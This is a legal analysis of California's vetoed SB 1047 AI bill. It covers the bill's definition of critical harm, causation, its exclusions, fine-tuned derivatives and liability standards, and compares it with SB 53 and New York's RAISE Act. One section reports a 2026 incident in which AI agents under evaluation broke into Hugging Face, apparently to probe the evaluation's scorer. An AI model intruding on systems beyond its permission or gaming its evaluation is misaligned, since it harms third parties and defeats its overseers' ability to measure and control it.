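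Part (A) of the definition directly covers downstream misuse, such as a terrorist following a model's instructions, because it does not require the model to act on its own.

The bill's definitions don't include "mass casualties". Casualties ordinarily include the injured as well as the dead, but a court would have had to decide how many people had to be harmed and how severe their injuries had to be. Those thresholds could decide a case about a chemical release that killed two people and hospitalized fifteen, though they would hardly matter after an engineered epidemic.

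### Limb (B): cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

Part (B) of the definition covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The model had to have conducted the attack or provided "precise instructions" for it. The bill defined critical infrastructure as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on physical security, economic security, public health or safety in California.

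The word "precise" excludes much ordinary help. A hacker might use a model to translate messages or to learn in general terms how power stations work. Neither would amount to precise instructions for an attack, even if the attack did enormous damage.

Earlier versions did not specify what kind of help a model had to give. The California State Assembly printed the proposed June amendments with the changes marked, and that text covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model had "caused or enabled". The June amendments also added mass casualties to part (B) of the definition. Previously it counted only damage of $500 million or more, so it would have excluded an attack that killed many hospital patients but caused less damage than that.

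### Limb (C): crimes by a model with little supervision

Limb (C) has the same minimum, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, but the harm must result from a model's own conduct. The model must act with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct must result in death, great bodily injury, property damage or property loss. The same conduct by a human would also have to be a crime under California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Soliciting or aiding such a crime counts too.

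Limb (C) does not require a grave crime. Theft requires intent, so even shoplifting is the right kind of offence, and only the size of the total harm limits the limb to disasters. The June text, by contrast, required conduct that would be a "serious or violent felony", which excludes most thefts and frauds in California. The enrolled bill therefore covered more kinds of crime than the version in print when Li and Lofgren wrote in August, and it would have covered a huge theft by an unsupervised model.

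Limb (C) could apply to misuse as well as to malfunctions. A customer could tell an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to steal money, then leave it to run for a month. The agent would be acting with little supervision, even though a person started the theft. The bill did not specify how closely a person had to watch the agent for the oversight to be more than "limited".

Some supporters described these two limbs as narrower than they were. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi described the $500 million test as covering damage to critical infrastructure, whether the model gave precise instructions or acted autonomously. That is right for limb (B), but limb (C) does not mention critical infrastructure. A model acting without supervision would have met limb (C)'s minimum by taking $500 million from private bank accounts.

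### What $500 million of damage meant

The $500 million figure appears only in parts (B) and (C) of the definition, both times as an alternative to mass casualties. Starting in 2026, the state would have raised it each year in line with California consumer prices. At 3% inflation, the first adjustment would have added $15 million.

Some real cyberattacks have caused losses above the bill's $500 million threshold, and others have fallen below it. Scripps Health, a hospital system in San Diego, reported that a ransomware attack in May 2021 had cost it $112.7 million by the end of June. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. UnitedHealth Group put the 2024 cost of an attack on Change Healthcare, its medical payments business, at about $3.1 billion. Colonial Pipeline's chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that the company had paid its attackers $4.4 million in 2021,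 but the attack also shut down a major fuel pipeline, which added to the cost.

Limb (B) also counted infrastructure only if its loss would have a debilitating effect in California. The Colonial pipeline runs from Texas to the north-east, so an attack on it might have fallen outside limb (B) however much it cost. Limbs (A) and (C) had no wording about where the effects must occur.

The bill also didn't define "damage". Most of the Scripps figure was lost revenue, not the cost of repairing computers. A cyberattack could reach $500 million fairly quickly if a court counted lost revenue, extra staff costs and the losses of other businesses that depended on the victim, but few would if it counted only physical destruction and repairs. Neither of the bill's $500 million provisions required a single victim to bear the whole loss.

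It is also unclear how far smaller losses could be added together. Limb (B) refers to a "series of cyberattacks", so its damage could build up over several attacks. Limb (C) has no similar wording, but it also does not require the damage to come from one event. If an unsupervised model committed 250 separate frauds of $2 million each, the total would be $500 million. A developer would argue that 250 moderate frauds are not one catastrophe. That argument fits the bill's purpose, but the legislature did not include limiting words such as "a single incident".

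### Limb (D): other grave harms

Subparagraph (D) adds "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity to those in (A) to (C). It has no dollar threshold, no list of methods and no requirement that the model act on its own. Some critics feared that a court could interpret these words to cover almost any harm that alarmed the public, and that one state would then be able to block advanced models nationwide. This fear had some basis, because the bill was to be liberally construed.

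Limb (D) is narrower than those critics acknowledged, because it covers only harms comparable in severity to those in (A) to (C). The smallest harms in those limbs are mass casualties and $500 million of damage, so a harm that comes nowhere near either does not qualify. The harm must also be one to public safety and security, and a company's loss of trade secrets, however valuable, is hard to fit into that phrase.

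American courts also tend to read general words at the end of a list as covering things similar to the specific items before them, a rule called *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"). An instruction to construe a law liberally can decide how a court reads ambiguous wording, but it does not let the court ignore the words "comparable severity".

Limb (D) covered harm caused in more ways than the other limbs. Suppose a model helped someone plan a bombing with ordinary explosives that killed 300 people. Limb (A) would not apply, because the bomb was not one of the four kinds of weapon it listed. Limb (B) would not apply without a cyberattack, nor would limb (C) if people directed the whole plan. Limb (D) would cover the bombing because the deaths would be comparable to those in limb (A).

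A harder case is one where a hacker does $600 million of damage to critical infrastructure with substantial but imprecise help from a model. Limb (B) does not cover that attack. The Attorney General could argue that limb (D) does, since it compares only the severity of the harm. The developer could answer that "other" means harms that the earlier limbs do not address, and that "precise" would have no effect if limb (D) covered every attack that the word excludes from limb (B). The developer has the better argument, but the wording does not rule out the Attorney General's.

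Some harms, such as the theft of military secrets or a day-long failure of emergency telephone lines, have no obvious dollar value or number of victims. It is unclear how a court would compare them with $500 million of damage. This uncertainty concerns very serious events, so it gives little support to the claim that developers would be liable for any misuse.

Critics had slightly more to object to in the spring, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised limb (D) as covering other comparably severe "threats". The June amendments changed the word to "harms", which excludes threats that have not yet hurt anyone. Developers' duties still concerned the risk of such harms.

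### Four cases

The cases below assume that the model made a real contribution to the harm and that none of the bill's exclusions applied.

| Case | Most relevant limb | Critical harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A political deepfake | (D) | No |
| A $2 million phishing fraud | (C), if the model ran it with little supervision | No |
| A $100 million ransomware attack on a hospital chain | (B) | Only if it caused mass casualties |
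| A $600 million attack on a power grid | (B) | Yes, if the model conducted the attack or gave precise instructions |

A fake video of a candidate can mislead voters and ruin a reputation. It involves no weapon or cyberattack and does not normally kill anyone or destroy property. Calling it a grave harm to public safety comparable to a nerve gas attack would stretch part (D) well past its wording. The answer could change if the video set off riots that killed hundreds of people, since the deaths would then make the harm comparable.

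The loss from the phishing fraud, which uses deceptive messages to trick people out of money, is 0.4% of the dollar threshold. If a person runs the fraud and uses the model only to write the messages, limb (C) does not apply. If the model runs it unsupervised, limb (C) covers this kind of crime, but the loss is much too small unless a court adds it to losses from many other frauds. Frauds of this size are far more common than attacks on power grids and make up much of what people would ordinarily mean by "any misuse".

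The hospital case is less certain. A large hospital chain is probably critical infrastructure, since its loss could have a debilitating effect on public health in the state. The $100 million in damage is only a fifth of the $500 million minimum, but limb (B) also covers mass casualties, and an attack that closes emergency rooms and delays operations can kill patients. The Attorney General would have had to show that the attack, and not the patients' illnesses, caused the deaths, and that there were enough deaths to count as mass casualties. An attack with few or no deaths would meet neither the damage test nor the casualty test.

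The attack on the power grid is the clearest critical harm of the four. A grid that serves California is critical infrastructure, and $600 million in damage would exceed the minimum even after some years of adjustment for inflation. The attack would have counted even if a human hacker had directed all of it, provided that the model supplied precise instructions. Opponents were right that the bill covered harm done by other people using a model, but the developer would have been liable only if the Attorney General also proved a violation.

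### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

SB 1047 never became law, so applying it to an event in 2026 only tests its definition of critical harm. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI determined on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents joined the attack and seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

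Limb (C) comes closest, because the agents appear to have acted with limited human oversight and knowingly entering a computer system without permission is a crime in California. But limb (C) also requires death, great bodily injury, property damage or property loss, and the total harm must reach mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The published findings concern unauthorised access and the agents' apparent aims. If the attack had killed people or cost $500 million, the accounts of it would almost certainly have led with that.

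Limb (B) has the same minimum, and it would be hard to describe Hugging Face as critical infrastructure for California. Limb (D) requires harm on a comparable scale. Based on the published accounts, the intrusion was not a critical harm under any of the four limbs. It was also not downstream misuse, because the agents' own developer was testing them and no customer had directed them to attack Hugging Face.

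OpenAI might still have had to report the attack. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a covered model autonomously doing something no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The definition set no minimum for damage. If the models were covered and the 72-hour deadline ran from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to notify the Attorney General. OpenAI could have argued that the attack revealed an existing risk without increasing it, and the bill is unclear on this point.

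### The thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York have since passed laws with different thresholds. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Both laws use the term "catastrophic risk" instead of "critical harm". The table compares the enrolled SB 1047 with the enacted SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and the amended New York text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

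| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million of damage, in limbs (B) and (C) | More than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of it |
| Number of incidents | A series of attacks counts in (B); (C) does not specify | A single incident |
| Cyberattack run by a person with a model's instructions | Included, if on critical infrastructure | Not listed |
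| Other grave harms | Included, if of comparable severity | No such clause |

New York's RAISE Act originally used different numbers. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 used SB 1047's term "critical harm" and required at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. One of its two categories closely resembled limb (C), covering conduct with limited human intervention that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed the replacement, which brought several definitions into line with California's, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

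The later laws removed much of the uncertainty in SB 1047's definition. They replaced "mass casualties" with a number, although people can still argue about which injuries are serious. The words "single incident" prevent anyone from adding up hundreds of small frauds. Both laws also exclude falls in the value of a company's shares. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists that exclusion among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. SB 1047 had no such exclusion, so the Attorney General could at least have argued that a $600 million fall in the value of a victim's shares was damage.

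The difference is largest for downstream misuse. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a cyberattack counts if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". A separate category covers models that evade the control of their developer or user. If a person attacks a power grid by following a model's instructions, the attack fits neither category, even if it causes several billion dollars in damage. The $600 million attack in the table of cases would also fall below the damage threshold.

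Both later definitions apply the $1 billion figure to weapons, so they are not narrower than SB 1047's in every respect. The contaminated port with a $2 billion clean-up cost would count under them if the model had given expert-level assistance with the device. Under SB 1047, whether it counted would have depended on limb (D). SB 53's definition mainly determines which risks developers must assess, disclose and report, whereas SB 1047's definition of critical harm would have determined which risks they had to take reasonable care to prevent.

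## How the model had to contribute to the harm

A disaster of the required size was a critical harm only if a covered model or a covered model derivative had "caused or materially enabled" it. A model that broke into a power company's network on its own and shut down the grid would have caused the damage, while one that gave a human hacker a working plan for the same attack may have materially enabled it. Most downstream misuse would fall under "materially enabled."

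Developers would have had to apply the test when they assessed a model before release, so a vague test would have been a problem even for a developer whose model never hurt anyone. The bill did not define "materially enabled", and because it never took effect, no court has interpreted the phrase as the bill used it.

### What "materially" added

In July the bill referred to a model that could "cause or enable" a critical harm. The legislature added "materially" in August, which thezvi took to require a significant contribution, one "robust and counterfactually important" to the outcome. He thought courts would probably have ignored small contributions anyway.

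At a minimum, the word excludes trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in a bomber's manifesto. Help that matters but isn't decisive is harder to classify. Suppose a group with trained chemists could have made a nerve agent in three years, and a model's advice cut that to six months. The developer would argue that the attack would have happened anyway. The Attorney General would answer that an earlier attack kills different people, and that the police might have caught the group if it had needed the full three years.

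"Enable" ordinarily means to make something possible, which favours the developer. But if the bill covered only help that was essential to the attack, "materially" would add little, because all essential help is material. The word makes more sense if help can enable an attack to varying degrees, and that reading favours the Attorney General.

The California Legislature's enrolled text uses "materially contribute" only in an exclusion for models combined with other software, but people, including thezvi, often describe it as the general test of the model's role in a harm. That makes the bill look somewhat broader than its text, because a model can contribute to a harm without enabling it. Similarly, someone who lends a torch to a burglar who already has three contributes to the burglary but hardly enables it. SB 53 later adopted the phrase for its general definition, which concerns the risk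 that a developer's activities will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### Causation and other people's crimes

In ordinary negligence cases, California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a standard jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, asks whether a reasonable person would think that the conduct helped to bring about the harm. A remote or trivial contribution is not enough, but the conduct need not be the only cause. An optional sentence adds the "but-for" test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

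Under these rules, a developer could not avoid liability just because a criminal used its model to cause the harm. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant remains responsible even if another person was also a substantial factor in causing the harm.

A third party's crime can relieve the defendant of all liability if it counts as a "superseding cause". Generally, the crime must have been extraordinary, and the defendant must have had no reason to expect it. The rule does not protect a defendant whose conduct was careless because it invited that kind of crime. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lobby lock after repeated break-ins cannot use it to avoid liability for the next burglary.

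SB 1047 would have made this defence difficult for developers. A company that had to test whether its model could help with biological weapons could hardly claim that it had no reason to expect someone to ask for that help. It would have had a better argument if the attacker had used a method that no competent tester could have anticipated at release.

The negligence rules would have guided a court, but it might not have been bound by them, because the Attorney General would have been suing over breaches of a statute. The words "caused or materially enabled" also leave some doubt about how closely the bill followed those rules. California law already treats a substantial factor as a cause, so the Attorney General could have argued that "materially enabled" must cover something more. A developer could have replied that the phrase only confirmed that indirect help counts.

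The sponsors' account supports the developer's reply. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that, on causation, there was "no intention to override" the background standard of tort law.

Assembly Bill 316 (California Legislature, 2025) has since barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A developer sued over a stranger's misuse can therefore still argue that the stranger was partly or wholly to blame.

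### Software combined with a model

The bill excluded three groups of harms from its definition of critical harm. One exclusion concerned other software, and was needed because the bill counted a copy of a covered model combined with other software as a derivative of that model.

Suppose a dam's control system includes a model that only translates its menus into Spanish. If a fault elsewhere in the software floods a town, the combined system, which is a derivative of the model, has caused the flood. The exclusion keeps the flood from counting as a critical harm if the model "did not materially contribute" to the other software's ability to cause or materially enable it.

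The same reasoning applies to misuse. If a hacker connects a model to an attack program and uses the model only to write progress reports, the exclusion applies, but not if the model finds the weaknesses that the program exploits.

### The developer's own part

The bill also excludes harms that the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model did not cause or materially enable. This adds a test of the developer's contribution to the main definition, which concerns only the model's. "Storage" matters for theft because criminals could copy a model's weights if the company kept them on a badly protected server.

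Calvin illustrated the exclusion with a bad actor who modifies a safe model to make it highly dangerous. The developer would not be responsible if that person could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch and access to the developer's model did not help. This example gives developers little comfort, because few criminals could spend $100 million on training a model, so a free copy would nearly always help.

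A developer would more often argue that the attacker could have used a different model. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* reads the exclusion as a but-for test, under which judges would consider whether the attacker "could have just caused the harm anyway". thezvi goes further, writing that a developer would be liable only if the attacker had no other means.

Suppose two companies release equally capable models and a terrorist uses one of them to cause harm. The company that made it could argue that the terrorist would otherwise have used the other model, and under a strict but-for test it would not be responsible. Courts relax that test when two causes both operate and either would have been enough, as when two fires merge and burn down a house, but a model the terrorist never used did not operate as a cause. The bill's text does not resolve this problem, which would have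 become more pressing as more companies released similar models.

thezvi also wrote that the harm had to result from the developer's failure to take reasonable care, and that a contribution by the model alone was not enough. The exclusion does not support this, since it refers to creating or releasing a model and not to doing so carelessly. The support comes from the penalty clause, which separately required the violation to have caused harm or posed an imminent risk.

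### Public information and the "ordinary person"

The remaining exclusion covers harms from information that a model outputs, if an ordinary person could reasonably get that information from a public source other than a covered model or derivative. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives bioweapon "cookbooks that are easily googleable" as an example. Wiener made the same distinction in his May letter when he discussed "marginal risk".

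An August amendment added the words "ordinary person". According to Calvin, they meant that information did not qualify for the exclusion if only people with highly specialised skills could access it. In his example, a model expertly combines obscure virology papers to help someone assemble and release a biological weapon. The exclusion would not protect the developer even if every paper were public.

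Critics objected that this penalised developers whose models explained public knowledge well. A developer might be liable if its model's clear explanations of bioengineering helped someone build a weapon, whereas a lecturer whose videos gave the same explanations to millions of people would not normally be liable if one viewer built one.

Defenders of the wording answered that it concerned what an ordinary person could access, whether or not they already knew it. They added that AI models too small for the bill to cover had already made much technical material easier to access. They also thought the lecturer was a poor comparison, because a model that guides one person through each step of making a weapon is more like an accomplice.

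The dispute depends largely on the word "accessible". If it means only that people can obtain the material, a free technical paper qualifies even if most readers cannot follow it, and the developer of a model that explained the paper would have a good claim to protection. If it means that people can also use the material, the exclusion does not cover the explanation. Calvin's reference to specialised skills supports the second meaning, but the ordinary sense of "publicly accessible" is closer to the first.

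His virology example might fall outside the exclusion under either meaning. An ordinary person may be unable to find obscure papers, let alone understand them. A synthesis may also contain conclusions that none of the papers states, and the model would then have produced new information.

To hold a developer liable for an explanation that fell outside the exclusion, the Attorney General would still have had to show that the explanation materially enabled a critical harm and that the developer had broken a duty. If the attacker could easily have paid a graduate student to explain the same papers, the model's help might not have been material. The objection about lecturers therefore has some merit, but it applies only when an explanation leads to a critical harm and the developer was at fault.

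The exclusion also covers only information that a model outputs. If an AI agent runs a well-known attack program against a water company, it is carrying out the attack, so the exclusion doesn't protect the developer, even though anyone could have downloaded the program.

SB 53's exclusion instead covers risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A foundation model is a general-purpose model of any size trained on broad data. This exclusion, too, was a concession to opponents.

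| What the model outputs | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon instructions that a simple web search finds | Excluded | Excluded |
| An obscure technical paper, repeated almost word for word | Probably not excluded | Excluded if the paper is public |
| A plain guide assembled from many such papers | Probably not excluded | Not excluded, unless a similar guide is public |
| An answer that smaller AI models also give the public | Excluded, if an ordinary person could get it from them | Not excluded on that ground, if they are foundation models |

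SB 53 avoids the argument about what an ordinary person can find or understand. It gives more protection to developers whose models repeat public material and little to those whose models make it easier to use. SB 1047's critics worried most about models that clearly explain difficult public papers. A developer could still fall outside SB 53's exclusion in that case, though the consequences would be milder.

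### A stranger removes a released model's safeguards

A company might spend $150 million training a model, teach it to refuse requests about weapons, and publish its weights. A stranger might then spend $500 fine-tuning away the refusals and use the model to design a pathogen that kills thousands of people.

Although the stranger committed murder, SB 1047 would not have counted them as a developer, because the $500 they spent modifying the model was far below the bill's $10 million threshold. The stranger therefore had no duty under the bill to test the modified model or report on it, and the company was the only developer involved.

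On these facts, the company's model probably materially enabled the harm. The fine-tuning removed the refusals but added no knowledge of biology, so the dangerous ability came from the company's training, and the company's release gave the stranger access to it. The public-information exclusion would help the company only if an ordinary person could have found the same design elsewhere, which is unlikely for a new pathogen. The company's best argument on causation would be that a rival's model would have served the stranger equally well.

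The answer could change if the stranger had contributed more to the model's dangerous ability. Suppose the original model contained little information about viruses, and the stranger trained it on a large collection of unpublished laboratory results. The company could then argue that the stranger's data supplied the dangerous ability. The Attorney General would reply that the data were useless without a model capable of learning from them. Under Calvin's account, the outcome would depend on how much having access to the company's model had helped the stranger.

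Midha's point about modified copies is only partly right in both versions of the case. The original model's contribution to the harm still mattered, and the company would have been liable only if it had also broken a duty, such as the duty to account for later modifications in its testing.

### The $10 million drafting question

The definition of a covered model derivative includes an awkward cost condition that complicates this case. Read literally, section 22602(f)(3) would exclude the copy that the stranger fine-tuned for $500, because the fine-tuning did not cost more than $10 million. It would still include a copy whose safeguards someone had removed by a method other than fine-tuning.

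The dollar figure was added late. In June, the California State Assembly described a derivative as including any copy fine-tuned with up to 3×10^25 operations, whatever the cost, and Foley & Lardner described it similarly in July. In August, the legislature added a $10 million minimum to the separate rule on when fine-tuning creates a new covered model. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) shows nearly identical cost wording in the definitions of a derivative and a covered model by 22 August.

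The most likely explanation is that a drafter copied the phrase from one definition to the other. In the definition of a covered model, the phrase exempts people who fine-tune a model at low cost from a developer's duties, which was the purpose Calvin described. Using it in the definition of a derivative would also free the original developer from responsibility for their copies, and Calvin did not mention that change.

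Commentators seem not to have noticed the problem with the bill's wording. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) listed fine-tuned copies as derivatives without mentioning a minimum cost. thezvi wrote that fine-tuned versions costing less than $10 million remained the original developer's responsibility, which is the opposite of the literal reading. Neither discussed the wording, so their summaries show how readers understood the bill, but not that anyone had considered the problem and resolved it.

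Falling computing prices also count against the literal reading. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3×10^25 operations cost $30 million, and the literal category contains only fine-tuning that costs between $10 million and $30 million. thezvi expected the price of 3×10^25 operations to fall below $10 million by January 2027. After that, no copy could have cost more than $10 million without exceeding the limit on operations, unless the state raised the limit. Courts try to avoid readings that leave a provision with nothing to cover.

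A developer would have answered that the words are plain and that a court should not rewrite a law to make someone liable for penalties. The argument is reasonable, although the instruction to interpret the act liberally weakens it.

Even the literal reading might not have protected the developer. The definition of critical harm also covers harms that a covered model itself materially enabled, and the company's original model was a covered model. The Attorney General could have argued that the original model enabled the deaths because the stranger's copy was based on it.

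The bill also had a separate category of derivative, with no cost condition, for copies combined with other software. The Attorney General could have relied on that category if the stranger had put the fine-tuned copy into a chat program. The developer would have objected that almost everyone runs a model with other software, so this reading would make the limits on fine-tuning pointless.

### When the fine-tuner became the developer

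The bill's threshold for transferring responsibility changed during 2024. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by thezvi, describes an earlier amendment under which a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original. The June committee amendments proposed a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations.

For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the two rules set similar thresholds, because 25% of that is 2.5×10^25. For a model trained with ten times as much computing power, the fixed figure is only about an eighth of what the percentage rule required, so responsibility would have passed to the fine-tuner after much less fine-tuning.

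Under the enrolled bill, a second company that spent $20 million fine-tuning a covered model with 4×10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. As its developer, the second company would have had its own duties to test the model and guard against misuse. The new model would have been too heavily fine-tuned to count as a derivative under section 22602(f)(3), so the original developer's duties over derivatives would not clearly have applied to it.

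The bill had no clause that released the first company, although supporters described this as a transfer of responsibility. The first company still owed every duty for its own model and for ordinary copies. Its safety protocol also had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way. If the company had carelessly released a model whose abilities later made a disaster possible, the Attorney General could have argued that the release materially enabled the disaster. That would have been harder to prove, because a second company had changed the model substantially and taken on its own duty to test it.

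Some fine-tuned models might have had no developer of their own and also not have counted as derivatives. For example, fine-tuning that used 4×10^25 operations and cost $8 million would not create a new covered model, because it would pass the threshold for operations but not the one for cost. The result would also exceed the limit for a fine-tuned derivative.

The same could happen if ten people improved a model in turn, each spending $4 million. None of them would be a developer, though their combined fine-tuning might exceed the limit for a derivative. Calvin expected courts to stop people from splitting up the work to avoid the threshold, but his answer does not cover people who had never coordinated. After a disaster involving their model, the Attorney General would probably have had to argue that the original model had materially enabled the disaster.

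## What a developer had to have done wrong

Section 22606(a) of the California Legislature's enrolled text would have let the Attorney General sue "for a violation of this chapter", but a disaster alone would not have been a violation. A developer that had met all its duties would have owed nothing under the bill if criminals used its model to cause a critical harm.

### The duties that concerned misuse

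Most of these duties are in section 22603. Subdivision (a)(3) required a safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol had to set out a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to explain how the tests assessed later modifications, which the bill defined to include "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". So a developer could not comply by testing only the version that refused dangerous requests.

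Subdivision (a)(4) required the developer to implement its protocol as written and did not mention reasonable care. If a company's protocol ruled out releasing any model that scored above 20% on a test of weapons knowledge, releasing one that scored 35% would have broken the law, whatever a reasonable developer would have done. This rule might have tempted companies to promise very little, but the protocol's protections also had to be good enough to satisfy the duty of reasonable care.

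Subdivision (a)(8) added a general duty to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks. A company could follow its protocol exactly and still breach this duty if it neglected an obvious precaution, such as excluding papers on dangerous viruses from the training data.

Subdivision (b) required a developer, before release, to assess the model's risks, keep test records and take reasonable care over safeguards. Skipping the assessment was a breach even if the model turned out to be safe, but a developer that made a sound assessment and reached the wrong answer had still met that requirement.

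Subdivision (c) banned developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The word "unreasonable" implies that a developer could lawfully release a model that posed some risk.

### Negligence and strict liability

Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, show the difference between negligence and strict liability. Each releases a model that cost $200 million to train. Hackers bypass both models' safeguards, get precise instructions for attacking a water system, and use each model to do $700 million of damage.

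Alder had hired outside experts to attack its model before release. They found that it would sometimes help with cyberattacks, so Alder strengthened the safeguards, tested them again and kept full records. The hackers used a method no researcher had described. Birch's own tests had shown that its model gave working attack plans in a third of attempts, but its managers released it unchanged and on schedule.

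SB 1047 was much closer to negligence than to strict liability. Both companies would pay under strict liability, because their models contributed to the damage in the same way, but under negligence Birch would pay and Alder probably would not. Birch breached the duty to take reasonable care over safeguards and almost certainly the ban on release. Alder had taken the precautions that a careful company would take, so the Attorney General would have struggled to identify a violation.

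Alder might still have broken one of the administrative rules, for example by losing some of its test records. But a civil penalty would have been unlikely, because losing the records would not have caused the attack.

Legal scholar Gabriel Weil criticised the bill for not imposing strict liability. In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), a commentary that the Institute for Law & AI republished from Lawfare, he wrote that the bill held developers liable "only when they fail to adopt specific precautionary measures". He argued that nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI safe, so a company could take every known precaution and still cause a catastrophe. Under strict liability, he argued, the company would have to pay anyway, which would give it a reason to invent better precautions.

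Weil compared training the largest models with blasting and crop dusting. American courts can impose strict liability for an uncommon activity that remains highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. He answered the objection that strict liability would inhibit innovation by arguing that a model whose benefits exceeded its harms should still be profitable. That argument is weaker for a company that gives away its model's weights, because other people receive most of the benefits while the company would pay for the harm.

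Weil's reading is good evidence about the bill because he wanted harsher liability and had no reason to play down what the bill already imposed. He was writing in May 2024 about a version with a more demanding standard than the enrolled bill. If that version did not impose strict liability, the later one is very unlikely to have done so.

### How a court would have judged reasonable care

Section 22606(b) lists four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care:

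1. the quality of its safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
3. how the protocol, both as written and as carried out, compared with those of other companies whose models were about as powerful;
4. how thoroughly it had investigated, recorded, assessed and managed the risks of critical harm.

The bill made these four considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could have lost a case despite doing well on all of them, or won despite doing badly on one. Matching the industry's usual practices would have helped a developer, but would not have been a complete defence if the whole industry was careless.

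All four considerations concern the developer's conduct, not the amount of damage that followed. Even with an excellent written protocol, Birch would have done badly on the fourth because it ignored its own results.

The list developed from five similar factors in the Legislature's 5 June version of the bill. Under that version, a new state office would have proposed jury instructions based on those factors, and the state's Judicial Council could have adopted or ignored the proposals. One factor was how carefully the developer had measured risks "insofar as reasonably possible given the state-of-the-art". The enrolled bill put the considerations into the law itself but dropped that phrase.

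The bill did not specify how much a developer had to spend on safety. In ordinary negligence cases, a common guide for courts is a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under it, leaving out a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm. For example, if a safeguard would reduce the chance of a $500 million attack from 2% to 1%, its expected benefit is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million. Leaving it out would be careless if it cost $1 million but not if it cost $20 million. However, nobody could have estimated such probabilities precisely for a new model.

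The ban on release is harder to interpret, because subdivision (c) mentions neither reasonable care nor what the developer knew. The four considerations apply to reasonable care, so they did not directly govern the ban. The Attorney General could have argued that even Alder broke it, since its model was dangerous on the day of release, even if no test could have revealed the danger. That reading would have brought the ban close to strict liability.

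Alder could have replied that whether a risk is unreasonable depends on what a careful company could have known at the time. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* supports this reply. It describes an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". Alder has the better argument, because almost any risk looks unreasonable once it has led to a catastrophe, but the bill did not state this standard explicitly.

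### Did developers have to prove that misuse was impossible?

Midha and other opponents said that developers would have to prove a negative. But in a lawsuit under the enrolled bill, the plaintiff would have had the burden of proof, as is normal in civil cases, because nothing in section 22606 shifted it to the developer.

The bill also allowed for some remaining risk. In its annual statement to the Attorney General, a developer had to assess the risk that following its protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harm. That requirement would make no sense if the developer first had to prove such harm impossible.

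The objection fitted earlier versions of the bill better. Before the 5 June version, a developer that wanted the limited duty exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which means showing that something is absent. Midha made his claim on 19 June, two weeks after "reasonable assurance" replaced that phrase. The table compares the 5 June text with the amendments in the California State Assembly's committee analysis of 18 June and with the enrolled bill.

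| | 5 June text | Committee text, 18 June | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of the protocol | Reasonable assurance that the model would have no hazardous capability, or that safeguards would prevent unreasonable risk | Reasonable assurance against producing a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk | Protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care |
| Testing plan before training | Specific tests and the results that would be sufficient | Specific tests that would be sufficient | A testing procedure, with the specific tests recorded before release |
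| Release | "Refrain" if an unreasonable risk remained | Banned if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause or enable critical harm | Banned if there was an unreasonable risk that it "will" cause or materially enable critical harm |
| Official guidance | Implement it | Consider it | Consider it, along with industry best practices |

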